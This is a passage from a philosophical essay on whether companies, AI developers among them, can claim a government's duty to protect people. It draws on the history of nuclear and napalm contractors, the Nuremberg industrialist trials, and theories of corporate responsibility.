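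Walter Carpenter, DuPont's wartime president, had also said that the company did not intend to stay in atomic weapons after the war. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, pleaded with Carpenter to continue, but he politely declined, and DuPont set 31 October 1946 as its departure date. General Electric later ran Hanford, although Groves had thought in 1942 that only DuPont could do the work. DuPont's withdrawal caused the government some trouble, but the country did not lose its supply of plutonium.

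In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, DuPont's president, wanted full responsibility for them and insisted on a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. DuPont again charged one dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government had only just paid the first dollar. The company ran the plant until 1989.

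Truman had already written a letter of this kind about Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico that engineered bomb components. The University of California managed Sandia but wanted to stop, because its regents thought a university should not do weapons work in peacetime. The Commission preferred the telephone company AT&T as the new manager and sent Truman several drafts to choose from. On 13 May Truman (1949) told AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that he had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest".

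*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, details Wilson's terms. The Justice Department had sued AT&T that January to separate it from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, yet the Commission wanted AT&T because it combined research with manufacturing. Wilson asked for an assurance that the government would not use the Sandia contract against the company in court, and he refused any profit or fee. He also wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and a statement explaining the decision to stockholders. On 1 July he accepted, writing that the Bell System, as AT&T's group of companies was known, had always been ready to do its part in national defence.

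Some people suspected that AT&T really wanted help with the lawsuit. Furman thinks it had other motives too, and points out that the suit was not dropped but continued until 1956, when AT&T accepted strict regulation but kept Western Electric. But Furman also reports that hints from the Commission's chairman gave Wilson the impression that the Justice Department would not press the case. Wilson's motives were probably mixed, but the government had still chosen the aim and asked for his company's help.

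AT&T worked without a fee, which made it harder to hold to account. General James McCormack, the Commission's head of military applications, wanted AT&T to accept a fee so that the Commission could criticise its work and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Western Electric's negotiator refused. The government also agreed to pay for injuries and damage to outsiders, even when the contractor's negligence had caused them. Phillip Wesson, secretary of the company that Western Electric set up to run Sandia, defended this promise by arguing that the contractor was in effect "an agency or instrumentality of the Government". A client can sue Kennan's lawyer for negligence, but under these terms a citizen whom AT&T harmed would have to seek compensation from the government.

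AT&T announced in May 1992 that it wanted to stop managing Sandia. The company said that the Cold War was over and that it wished to concentrate on telecommunications. Physics Today reported in 1993 that the Energy Department had invited 140 organisations to bid and had chosen the defence contractor Martin Marietta, which would receive 10.3 million dollars in fees in its first year. The new manager insisted on keeping the laboratory's director. Sandia went on doing the same work for the same government, with no visible change in its purpose, although its manager now received the profit that Wilson had refused.

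### Calls to stop

General Electric had worked on nuclear weapons since the Manhattan Project, and by the 1980s it made more parts for more weapons systems than any other company. The campaign group INFACT demanded that GE stop its nuclear weapons work, and also wanted to end the influence of large corporations over security decisions. It warned GE in 1985 and launched a boycott of the company's consumer products on 12 June 1986. By January 1989 more than 270,000 people had signed pledges, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989).

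This second demand challenged the contractors' central defence, that they were only doing what the government asked. DuPont and AT&T could show that the government had come to them. INFACT alleged that GE had helped to shape the government's choices for its own gain, and if that was true, GE could hardly use the same defence. INFACT's evidence included contract figures, reported in Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988), showing that GE's prime contracts for nuclear weapons rose from 2.2 billion dollars in 1980 to 6.8 billion in 1986. The figures show that GE gained from President Reagan's military build-up, but not that it caused it. GE's own annual report named aerospace as an area of growth, which is a commercial rather than a patriotic reason for the work.

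In November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT called off the boycott the following April, and Corporate Accountability's *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993) claims the sale as a victory. But people who followed GE closely told Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, that the sale fitted the company's habit of shedding businesses that did not meet its criteria. In *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit*, the analyst George Podrasky predicted that defence spending would fall by 5 per cent in real terms within five years. The boycott may have made GE more willing to sell, but the commercial reasons for selling would have applied without it.

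The sale did not reduce the number of American weapons either, since Martin Marietta bought the business as a going concern. GE also kept a financial interest in the business through preferred shares in the buyer, which it held from the sale until a swap it agreed to in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units*.

Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, appealed to workers rather than to a company. About 2,400 people worked at the Pantex plant near his city, assembling all the nuclear weapons made in the United States. Sojourners reprints part of a statement he issued on 21 August 1981, after Reagan decided to build the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. In it, Matthiesen urged people who made and stockpiled nuclear bombs to consider what they were doing, "to resign from such activities", and to look for peaceful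 work. He told The Texas Observer (1981) that he thought he was the first American Catholic bishop to raise the issue. On 12 September, the other bishops of Texas supported his appeal to the workers to think about the ethics of their jobs.

Matthiesen asked nothing of the contractor that ran the plant, so no firm gave a reason in this case. He asked each worker to judge the work for himself, whoever had ordered it. If making the weapons is prohibited, a government contract does not exempt the assembler, just as orders did not exempt soldiers in the view of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez. If most of the 2,400 workers had resigned together, they could have halted American warhead assembly for a time. A worker who left alone would, in Matthiesen's view, have avoided taking part in the wrong, but the plant would have replaced him.

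The American bishops as a body had accepted deterrence on conditions, so they could not simply tell Catholics to leave the plants, because if a country may keep a deterrent for the time being, somebody may maintain it. *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983) addressed people in the defence industries directly, without claiming to have clear answers to their personal and professional choices. The bishops expected consciences to differ, and they promised the Church's support to people who left such work and to people who stayed. Their acceptance of deterrence thus permitted workers to stay only if the workers' own judgement allowed it.

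### Napalm and the trials of German industrialists

Dow Chemical made napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to skin as it burns, for American forces in Vietnam after winning a contract the government had put out to bid in 1965. Students across the country protested against the company's campus recruiters. Dow's president, Herbert Doan, told Time in *Ire Against Fire* that napalm had no economic importance for the company and that principle was at stake. He said that as long as the United States was involved in Vietnam, Dow believed in "fulfilling our responsibility".

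The figures support Doan about the money. About 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on napalm, and The Harvard Crimson's *The World of Dow* (1968) puts napalm's share of the business at half of one per cent. But if the contract mattered so little, Dow could have given it up at little cost and did not need it to survive. Doan gave the Crimson's reporter a different reason, that Dow could do more good "by doing business than by turning to social questions". This general defence of profit-seeking would cover making napalm for any lawful customer, whereas his appeal to a national responsibility covers only what the country had asked for.

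Dow's board discussed in 1967 whether to stop making napalm, and some directors wanted to, according to International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*. Dow continued production until about June 1969, and napalm remained in use afterward. In 1972 the South Vietnamese air force dropped it on the village of Trang Bang, the attack that led to the famous photograph of a burned girl running down a road.

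Dow gives a different explanation for making Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed on Vietnamese forests. Its *Agent Orange* states that the government compelled production under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require firms to fill its orders. A company under such an order can at least say that it had no lawful way to refuse, whereas one that bids for a contract has judged for itself that it may do the work, even if it later calls the work a duty.

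American judges had to decide how far to accept such pleas when they tried German executives from the Flick steel concern, the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp at Nuremberg after the Second World War. In the Farben case, prosecutors charged the defendants with helping to plan and wage aggressive war, plundering factories in occupied countries and using slave labour. According to the official trial record, which the Mazal Library reproduces, the judges convicted nobody of crimes against peace. They convicted nine men of plunder and five of slave labour, including one man convicted of both.

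In *The IG Farben Trial*, decided on 30 July 1948, the judges of the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg treated the company's executives as followers, rather than leaders, of the Hitler government's war policy. They feared that a lower standard for guilt would leave no clear line between these men and the mass of Germans who had supported the war. Defendants who had used forced workers pleaded that the regime gave them no choice. The judges accepted that necessity could excuse a man, but not one who had acted on his own initiative or gone beyond what the regime required. The slave labour convictions concerned the plant that Farben built at Auschwitz.

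Judge Paul Hebert agreed with the acquittals only because the evidence fell short of the standard for a crime. He wrote of "participation in armament on a gigantic scale with reckless disregard of the consequences", so the acquittals do not show that arming Germany was blameless. Still, the distinction between the charges makes moral sense as well as legal sense. The government that starts a war bears the main responsibility for starting it, but whoever works prisoners to death is responsible for those deaths, no matter who set the production target.

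### Whether AI companies can borrow the same justification

DuPont, AT&T and Dow all relied on the government's authority to justify their work. The government had the duty to protect the country and the mandate to decide how, it decided that the country needed plutonium or napalm, and the company did what the government asked. A company that argues this way claims only to have carried out the government's decision, not to have taken on its duty. Wilson's insistence on a record of who approached whom makes sense on this view, because the argument fails if the company thought of the work first and then persuaded the government to ask for it.

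A company that relies on a government's justification can have no better justification than the government has. If McMahan was right that deterrence endangered the people it was meant to protect, Truman's letter could not make it right to produce more plutonium at Savannah River. The letter might still excuse Greenewalt, who had some reason to trust officials with access to secret intelligence that he had never seen. Dow's directors had a weaker excuse, because the effects of napalm were on television. No government could justify Farben's use of slave labour, since governments have no right to use it themselves.

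Unlike the companies that built nuclear weapons, AI companies started on their own initiative, before the military approached them. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Defence contracts came later. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to 200 million dollars, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

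Suppose a man buys a fast boat to take tourists fishing, and he races it close to bathers. Later the town hires him to carry rescue equipment on Saturdays. If a bather complains about his speed on a Tuesday, he cannot answer that he works for the town, because the town hired a boat he already had and did not decide that he should own one or how fast he should drive it. Similarly, a defence contract can cover the work a company does under it, such as adapting a model to help military analysts. It does not cover the company's earlier decision to build the most capable models it could, or the next model it trains mainly for commercial customers.

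Governments often adopt what private people have begun. If a president wrote to an AI company, as Truman wrote to Wilson, and asked it to build a more capable model because the country needed one, the company could cite the request from then on, but only for what the president had asked for. A purchase is much weaker than such a request. A ministry that buys lorries has not decided that the manufacturer should double its output, and a ministry that buys access to a model may have no view on how quickly the seller should train a better one.

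The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that a company can sometimes rely very little on the government's security duties to justify its own actions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make the company hand over its technology, then days later designated it a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation on 27 August and pointed out the contradiction. Officials who treat a firm as both indispensable and dangerous within a few days have not settled what the country needs from it, so the firm cannot cite a definite security need.

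An order under the Act would have put Anthropic closer to Dow's position on Agent Orange than to its position on napalm. Anthropic could then have pleaded legal compulsion for supplying Claude, but not for creating it. As with the Farben executives, the plea would not have covered anything the company did beyond what the order required.

Many things that AI companies do, such as selling software that harms no one, don't need a government's request to justify them. Whether a government asked for the work matters more when critics say that training a more capable model exposes other people to grave risks. DuPont could answer a similar charge about plutonium by saying that the president had weighed the danger against the country's needs. When an AI company trains a model on its own initiative, its executives make that judgment themselves.

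## Whether a duty to protect can pass to a company

An AI company that trains a model on its own initiative cannot point to a president's decision, as DuPont could. It might reply that it needs no such decision because it has its own duty to protect people, but that duty would need a basis. *The agents of justice* (Hickey, Meijers and colleagues, 2021) lists five grounds on which an agent may have a special responsibility for justice: the authority of an office, a part in a past wrong, benefit from an injustice, the capacity to help, and membership of a group. People who think that AI companies have acquired a duty to protect appeal to similar grounds. They may say that the government hired a company for the job, that the government has neglected the job and someone else must do it, that a company able to protect people ought to do so, or that a company owes its country a part in the common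 defence.

### The division of labour in the UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under them, states have a duty to protect people in their territory against abuses by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with harm they help to cause. The danger here comes from businesses such as mines and clothing factories, whereas in the nuclear debate it came from foreign armies. But the Principles still distinguish the state's duty to stop others from doing harm from the responsibility to do no harm oneself.

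The responsibility to respect can be demanding. A clothing brand that buys from a factory with locked fire exits should use its influence over the factory owner, since its orders connect it to the danger. An AI company should ask who might use its model to make a poison or break into a power station, and it may have to withhold the model if it can't prevent such misuse. But under the Principles, the brand is not responsible for factories it has never dealt with, and an AI company has no responsibility to build a stronger model than its Chinese rivals to keep Americans safe.

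According to the Principles' official commentary, a company keeps its own responsibility even where the state neglects its duty. So the state's neglect does not transfer that duty to the company. But the Principles are not binding law, and one could argue that they require too little of companies.

### Hiring a company to protect people

Suppose a town dismisses its lifeguards and pays a firm to guard the beach. The firm's employees owe the swimmers what the lifeguards owed them. If an employee falls asleep and a child drowns, the firm can't say that the duty belonged to the town. A contract can therefore give a company a special duty.

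But the town still decides how many guards it needs and when to close the beach. Can a government contract out that kind of judgement too? The private military companies that worked in Iraq and Afghanistan are a good test because their work was so close to the core of defence.

The political theorist James Pattison summarises his research on private military firms in openDemocracy's *Hazards of going to war for profit*. Iraq had roughly one private contractor for every American soldier, and in Afghanistan the ratio peaked at 1.6 contractors per soldier. Contractors guarded convoys, trained police and interrogated prisoners, and a firm called Aegis coordinated the other firms. Some decisions clearly passed to companies. But Pattison writes that the Bush administration was apparently able to employ 155,500 contractors in Iraq without seeking approval from Congress for extra troops. Hiring the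 firms shifted power over the size of the war from Congress to the president, and gave the firms no authority to decide whether it should grow.

Pattison also gives examples of how a contract falls short of a government's duty. In 1992 the United Nations reportedly asked the company DSL for 7,000 people to protect relief convoys in Somalia, and DSL refused. It could do so because a firm has no duty under a contract it has not signed, whereas poor terms do not entitle an army to refuse to fight.

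Blackwater is another example. It had an impressive record of protecting its clients' convoys in Iraq, but its drivers allegedly used the wrong side of the road and fired at civilian vehicles. This turned local people against the American effort and, in Pattison's view, made the country less secure in the long run. The firm did what its clients paid for and was not responsible for weighing the convoys' safety against everyone else's.

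In *The Morality of Private War*, Pattison considers whether a state that employs private military companies abdicates an essential responsibility, and he argues against using them in most cases. The philosopher Cécile Fabre rejects the usual condemnation of mercenaries and holds that they are legitimate under certain conditions. In an earlier article, *Just War Theory and the Privatization of Military Force*, Pattison finds that hiring these companies is largely consistent with the rule that only a legitimate authority may wage war, although it undermines two of the main reasons for the rule. If Fabre is right that a soldier may fight for pay in a just war, her view defends the soldier who accepts the government's decision to fight, but it doesn't give his employer any authority to make that decision.

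Legislatures sometimes delegate judgement, as when they let a central bank set interest rates. Central bankers hold public office and must explain themselves to the legislature, which can change their instructions. If Congress asked an AI company to decide which foreign threats matter and how to meet them, it would be delegating judgement to a company whose directors answer to shareholders. Congress could impose a central banker's obligations on a company by statute, but it has not done this for any AI company.

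Judgement can also pass to a company without anyone deciding that it should. Officials who can't test a model themselves have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. Governments therefore have a reason to acquire expertise, since a ministry can't properly supervise a contractor whose advice it can't check.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as the government refusing to let private companies decide how AI is used for security. The preprint predates the August ruling that the action was illegal, so the episode is weak evidence of a settled policy. Even Anthropic claimed only that it could refuse two uses of its own model, which is far less than deciding what the country needs for its defence.

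A contract therefore gives a company at most a duty to do the agreed task carefully until the contract ends, and to warn its client about dangers it discovers. If a firm guarding a beach notices a dangerous current, it must tell the town, but it can't extend its own contract because of the current.

### When a government fails to act

Onora O'Neill gave the argument from government failure its best-known form in *Agents of Justice* (2001). Writers on global justice often assume that states are the primary agents of justice and that everyone else helps mainly by complying with just states. O'Neill points out that this assumption runs into difficulty when states are unjust or weak. O'Neill (2012), in *Global justice*, also criticizes many authors for assuming, without sufficient argument, that the primary agents must be states.

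Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, describes primary agents, which can determine how a society puts principles of justice into practice, and secondary agents, which contribute by complying with primary agents' demands. A company is normally a secondary agent, so obeying just laws is enough. If the state is unable or unwilling to secure justice, a company with the power to help may have to do more. O'Neill does not think companies generally make good substitutes for states. According to Williams, she considers states the best primary agents available, although they often perform poorly.

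Many people think the American government has been too slow to control advanced AI. Their best recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as those related to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to prevent the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will oversee both.

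Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

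The companies later agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House announced that the board committees would meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Voluntary commitments like these may come to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). This gives some protection, but much less than a law with penalties would.

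The American government has not failed in O'Neill's sense. It is not weak, and it chose voluntary promises over regulation. Congress can reverse that choice, and voters can punish it. A passer-by may take charge of a rescue when the lifeguard has collapsed, but not because he thinks the lifeguard should have closed the beach an hour ago. If a policy that a company thought mistaken counted as a failure of the state, any company that lost a policy dispute could claim the government's responsibilities.

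A bad enough government decision leaves people as unprotected as no decision at all. If a model helped a terrorist release a disease, it would be little comfort to the victims that officials had considered regulation and decided against it. But the danger in this example comes from the companies' own products, and a company can reduce it by controlling its model, which it ought to do anyway under the responsibility to respect. The accord likewise makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". The gap that the government has left therefore gives a company stronger reasons to be careful, but the company can act on them without inheriting a duty to protect.

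The argument is weakest for threats from abroad, which is where a company would most like to use it. The United States has armed forces and intelligence services, and in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. The director of national intelligence heads the force, which is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead. This policy may be unwise, but a government pursuing it has not abandoned defence.

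Williams's proposal for ranking agents supports the same distinction. He looks first to whoever has the role, then to those who took part in the injustice, and lastly to others according to their ability. When workers are exploited, companies rank high because they often profit from it. In a genocide that calls for military intervention, he finds it implausible that a company would have to intervene even after others had failed, and he thinks it may leave the task to agents with international authority. An attack by a foreign state resembles the genocide case, but harm from a company's own model is closer to the exploitation case, so the company would rank high among those expected to put things right.

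A company that bases its authority on the government's failure should also try to end that failure. In comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint lists obligations, such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, that depend on steps it does not mention. O'Neill's argument could require a company to help officials work out those steps. A company that lobbied against regulation could not legitimately cite the lack of regulation as the source of its authority.

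### When a company is able to help

A company may be the only party able to prevent a harm, whether or not a government has failed. In the classic account of why this matters, *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that people have a special responsibility to protect those whose interests are vulnerable to their choices, and that the responsibility is stronger the more they can affect those interests. This explains why parents owe so much to a baby, who never agreed to anything with them. It also applies to strangers who happen to be in a position to help.

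Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw, unknown to anyone else, in the software that runs hospital ventilators. Patients' safety depends on whether the company reports it. Goodin's principle implies that the company must do so, and most people would agree, even though no contract requires it and no government has neglected anything. Reporting the flaw is an easy rescue, so the company's ability to help creates a duty.

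Extending this to national defence is harder. Williams thinks ability alone is a poor basis for assigning responsibility. It ignores how heavy the burden would be for those who are able, so the burden may fall on someone who saved his resources and not on someone who squandered his, even if the second person helped cause the problem. Among AI companies, a careful firm that hired a large security team would have to defend everyone, while a reckless competitor without one would owe nothing. Also, nobody can be sure beforehand who is able to remedy a large injustice, and almost everyone can contribute something, so the responsibility is spread very thinly.

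The last point has less force for the few companies that clearly have unusual abilities. But if a company understands a technology better than the officials who might supervise it, it is hard for anyone to tell when the company has made a mistake or favoured itself. Suppose the ventilator company secretly repaired some hospitals' systems without permission and left others alone because it judged them less important. It would be exercising power over people who could neither question the choice nor remove those who made it. The greater its technical lead, the stronger the reason to limit its role to reporting the flaw and helping whoever is in charge.

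Goodin's principle can accommodate this. Besides asking the strong to protect the weak, he thinks people should reduce the kinds of dependence that let one party dominate another. When people are vulnerable to a group, he thinks the group should organise a scheme to protect them. Applied to AI, this supports joint standards among the leading companies, which the signatories of the accord have promised to discuss, and giving public officials the knowledge to check those standards.

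A company can also increase its own obligations by volunteering. Hickey and colleagues distinguish being responsible for justice from being committed to it. Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, seems not to be responsible for cutting the world's emissions, but she is certainly committed to it. They suggest, however, that a lasting commitment may produce a responsibility, because other people come to expect the help and it would then be wrong to disappoint them. If a company has scanned hospital software for free for three years and the hospitals have dismissed their own testers, it can't stop without notice, but it owes them only a reasonable period to make other arrangements.

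The principle also applies to harm that a company might do. If millions of people are vulnerable to a company's decision to build a more capable model, the company has to protect them when it makes that decision, which may mean building the model more slowly or not at all. So a company's ability to help isn't only a reason to move faster.

### Whether companies owe their country a part in its defence

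Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska's *The Technological Republic* (2025) bases the obligation on citizenship. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to the American military and to other governments, and Zamiska works for him. They argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the country that made their success possible and are obliged to help defend it. They criticise technology companies that devote talent to shopping and photo-sharing, and staff who refuse to help the military, such as the Google employees who protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. They think engineers should build better rifles and software for marines who ask for them, even while the country debates whether to use force abroad.

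Palantir profits when companies and officials accept this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. It is mainly an appeal to fairness. Silicon Valley grew up with government research money, under laws that protected its investments, in a country that other people risked their lives to defend. Someone who takes these benefits and leaves all the unpleasant work to others is a free rider.

One difficulty is that the country protects every business, including bakeries, and owners usually repay that debt through taxes. Karp and Zamiska could answer that a skill matters when few people have it, since a country at war needs surgeons more than it needs another baker. That seems right, but the country still has to decide how to recruit surgeons, and most democracies in peacetime ask for volunteers. Pattison (2013) compares volunteers, conscripts and private contractors, and concludes that volunteer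 forces, despite their own problems, are generally the most legitimate way to organise a military. If citizens may generally choose whether to enlist, it would be odd for an engineer to have a strict duty to write military software.

Citizenship is also a relation between a person and a country. A company has a legal address, which its directors can change, but it can't vote or serve on a jury. Its American employees may have duties as citizens, which might lead them to press the company to take defence work, but those duties would not make the company itself a defender of the country.

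Even if Karp and Zamiska are right about the debt, a citizen meets it by contributing to a defence that the government directs. A conscript owes his service, but he has only one vote, like everyone else, on whether the war is wise. An engineer who built the marine's software would be in the same position. So this argument may give people in AI companies a strong reason, and in a real emergency perhaps a duty, to help when their government asks. It doesn't support an executive who decides on his own that the country needs a more capable model.

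### Whose citizens a multinational would protect

These arguments are easier to make about a company that belongs to one country. Imagine an AI company with its headquarters in California and laboratories in London and Bangalore. A third of its engineers are not American, investors in Japan and the Gulf own a large share, and most people who use its model live outside the United States. If this company had a duty to protect people, it is unclear whom it would have to protect.

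Companies like this fit badly into theories that divide the world into states. O'Neill (2000) notes in *Civic and Cosmopolitan Justice* that the location and boundaries of powerful non-state actors, including corporations, are "often not well-defined".

If the duty comes from a contract, the answer depends on the client, and a company can have two clients whose interests conflict. It might help the American government find weaknesses in foreign networks while helping the Indian government defend its own, and one day a weakness it found for the first would also be in the second's networks. Kennan's lawyer could not act for both sides in a lawsuit. The company could avoid the conflict by serving only one government, but it would then be choosing whom to protect, and a government doesn't choose its people in this way.

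If the duty comes from government failure, the company should first protect people where the state is weakest. O'Neill had weak and unjust states in mind, and the United States is the strongest state the company deals with. Users in a country without working courts or police would have a stronger claim to the company's protection than Californians. Someone hoping to use the argument to justify an American lead in AI would want the opposite result.

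Goodin's vulnerability principle gives the widest answer, under which the duty is general. A hospital patient in Lagos and one in Chicago depend equally on whether the company reports the flaw in their ventilators, so it owes both a warning. To justify protecting Americans but not Nigerians, the company would need a reason other than its ability to help.

Karp and Zamiska's argument would give people in the same office different duties. A French engineer would owe a debt to France and an Indian engineer would owe one to India. These debts would not add up to a single duty for the company. If the debt is instead owed to the place where the company grew rich, the company owes it to the United States, but foreign markets and foreign graduates also contributed to its wealth.

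A defender of the company could fairly reply that foreign citizens serve in the American armed forces and foreign investors lend money to the American government, yet the army still has one people to defend. So the nationality of employees and investors does not settle whether a duty to protect can pass to a company. That depends on whether the organisation acts for a particular people, as a government does by law. A company could write into its charter that it acts for the American people, but this alone would not make it their representative, just as a lawyer does not gain a client by announcing that he represents her.

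Foreign governments may treat an AI company as part of the state, whether or not it has taken on the state's duty to protect. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that when the AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo was made by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may see close links between companies and the American government even where few exist, and that a rival who feared that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten its survival might attack first. They think an advantage large enough to pose that threat may not be technically possible, but that fear of it could still be dangerous.

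A multinational can endanger the people of a country without having any duty to defend them. Americans might suffer retaliation for a breakthrough that a company made in London with Japanese money. The company therefore has a reason to be careful about how its work looks abroad, as part of the ordinary duty not to expose others to harm. The responsibility to respect human rights covers the people it endangers whatever their nationality, so the company doesn't have to decide whom it must protect before acting with care.

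### Setting the arguments against the features of governments

The duty to protect fell on governments because they have authority to act for their people, answer to them, control most of the means of defence and are responsible for all of their interests together. The four arguments differ greatly in how far they show that a company has these features.

| Source of the company's duty | Authority to act for the people protected | Accountability to them | Control of the means of defence | Responsibility for all their interests |
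|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or statute | For the agreed task | Indirect, through the government that hired it | Only what the task involves | Stays with the government |
| Government failure | None, though an emergency may excuse acting | None | Only where nobody else can act | None |
| Ability to help | None | None | Possibly, while it leads its rivals | None |
| Citizenship | None over other citizens | That of any citizen, through the law | Shared with everyone else | Shared, through the vote |

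A contract is the strongest basis for passing a duty to protect to a company because the company acts on the government's authority, but for the same reason the government keeps the main decisions. A company's ability to help brings it closest to a government's position in having the means of defence, but only if it is far ahead of its domestic competitors. People depend heavily on such a company, but its lead does not make it accountable to them.

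A single company might combine the features that support a government's duty to protect. Suppose one American company were years ahead of every rival, and Congress charged it by statute with defending the country's computer networks. Suppose the statute also let a congressional committee dismiss the company's directors and barred it from working for any other government. The company would then have authority, accountability and most of the means, and it would be hard to deny that it had a duty to protect Americans. It would also be much like a government agency, except that it would have shareholders. Congress would still have to weigh network defence against schools and hospitals when it set the company's budget.

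## Owners, competitors and the survival of a company

No statute has charged an AI company with defending Americans, so its executives cannot claim the government's duty. They can claim a narrower one. Shareholders have put money into the company, and an executive who slows the work may cost them a great deal. The trustee argument, which Morgenthau and Kennan made about governments, can be rewritten for him:

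1. Managers have a duty to look after the interests of the company's owners.
2. They hold the owners' money in trust, so they may not give it up for the sake of their own moral scruples.
3. If the company held back alone, competitors would take its customers and the owners would lose money.
4. So managers may not hold back alone, unless a weightier duty forbids the work.

### Friedman's case

*A Friedman doctrine*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1970), is the best-known defence of the first two steps. Friedman called a corporate executive an employee of the business's owners, whose job is to run it as they wish. That generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". As a private person, the executive may have other responsibilities, such as to his church or his country. He may give them his own money, or leave his job to join the army, but then he acts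 "as a principal, not an agent". Kennan later drew the same contrast for governments.

Friedman's main argument is about authority. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes out of shareholders' returns, customers' prices or employees' wages. In effect, he taxes these people and decides how to spend the proceeds. Legislatures and courts control taxation, but the shareholders chose him to make money for them. Friedman says that if the executive is going to act as a civil servant, he should be chosen through a political process.

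Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend the money well, since knowing how to run a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation. Shareholders may dismiss the executive, and customers may leave for less scrupulous firms. Friedman argues that people who think urgent problems cannot wait for politics have failed to persuade a majority and want to get undemocratically what they could not get by democratic means.

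An AI executive who delays a profitable model for six months because he fears that terrorists could misuse it seems to fit this description. He is spending shareholders' money on public safety, and nobody elected him to decide how much to spend. But the argument also applies to an executive who builds an unprofitable model because he thinks the country needs it. Governments pay for defence out of taxes, and Friedman lists country among the responsibilities a man has as a private person. So a company that relies on Friedman to reject calls for restraint cannot also say that it builds its models for the nation. If the models are profitable anyway, Friedman would probably regard the patriotic explanation as a "cloak", his word for the public-spirited reasons companies give for actions they would have taken for profit.

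Milton Friedman leaves more room for restraint than his reputation suggests. Owners may want something other than profit, as when they set up a hospital as a charity, and its manager should then pursue that goal. A sole owner may give up profit for a cause because the money is his own. Spending that looks charitable may also serve the company in the long run, as when a large employer pays for amenities in a small town to attract staff.

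### What owners may not ask of a manager

Friedman treats the extra money a company spends on reducing pollution as a gift from the owners to the public, but it is a gift only if the owners were entitled to pollute.

The usual alternative to Friedman's view is that managers should consider all "stakeholders", meaning everyone who affects the company or whom it affects. Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, distinguished two ways of doing this and found both unsatisfactory. In the first, a manager considers other people only because they can help or hurt the owners, as a mining company might placate a village that could block its road. Goodpaster calls this approach "strategic" and thinks it yields business without ethics. In the second, the manager owes the village the same loyalty that he owes the owners. Goodpaster calls this "multi-fiduciary" and thinks it yields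 ethics without business, since the owners would no longer have anyone acting for them in particular.

Goodpaster's own proposal keeps the special duty to owners but limits it, using the old legal maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. Investors cannot expect managers to violate the community's reasonable ethical expectations, because the investors may not do so themselves. For example, a landlord who may not cut off a tenant's heating in January may not hire an agent to do it. Goodpaster suggests that this principle might extend to law, medicine and government.

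If it would be wrong for investors to expose strangers to a serious risk of a new disease for profit, it is also wrong for managers to do so on the investors' behalf. The investors never had a claim to that profit, so an executive who refuses to impose the risk is not sacrificing their money.

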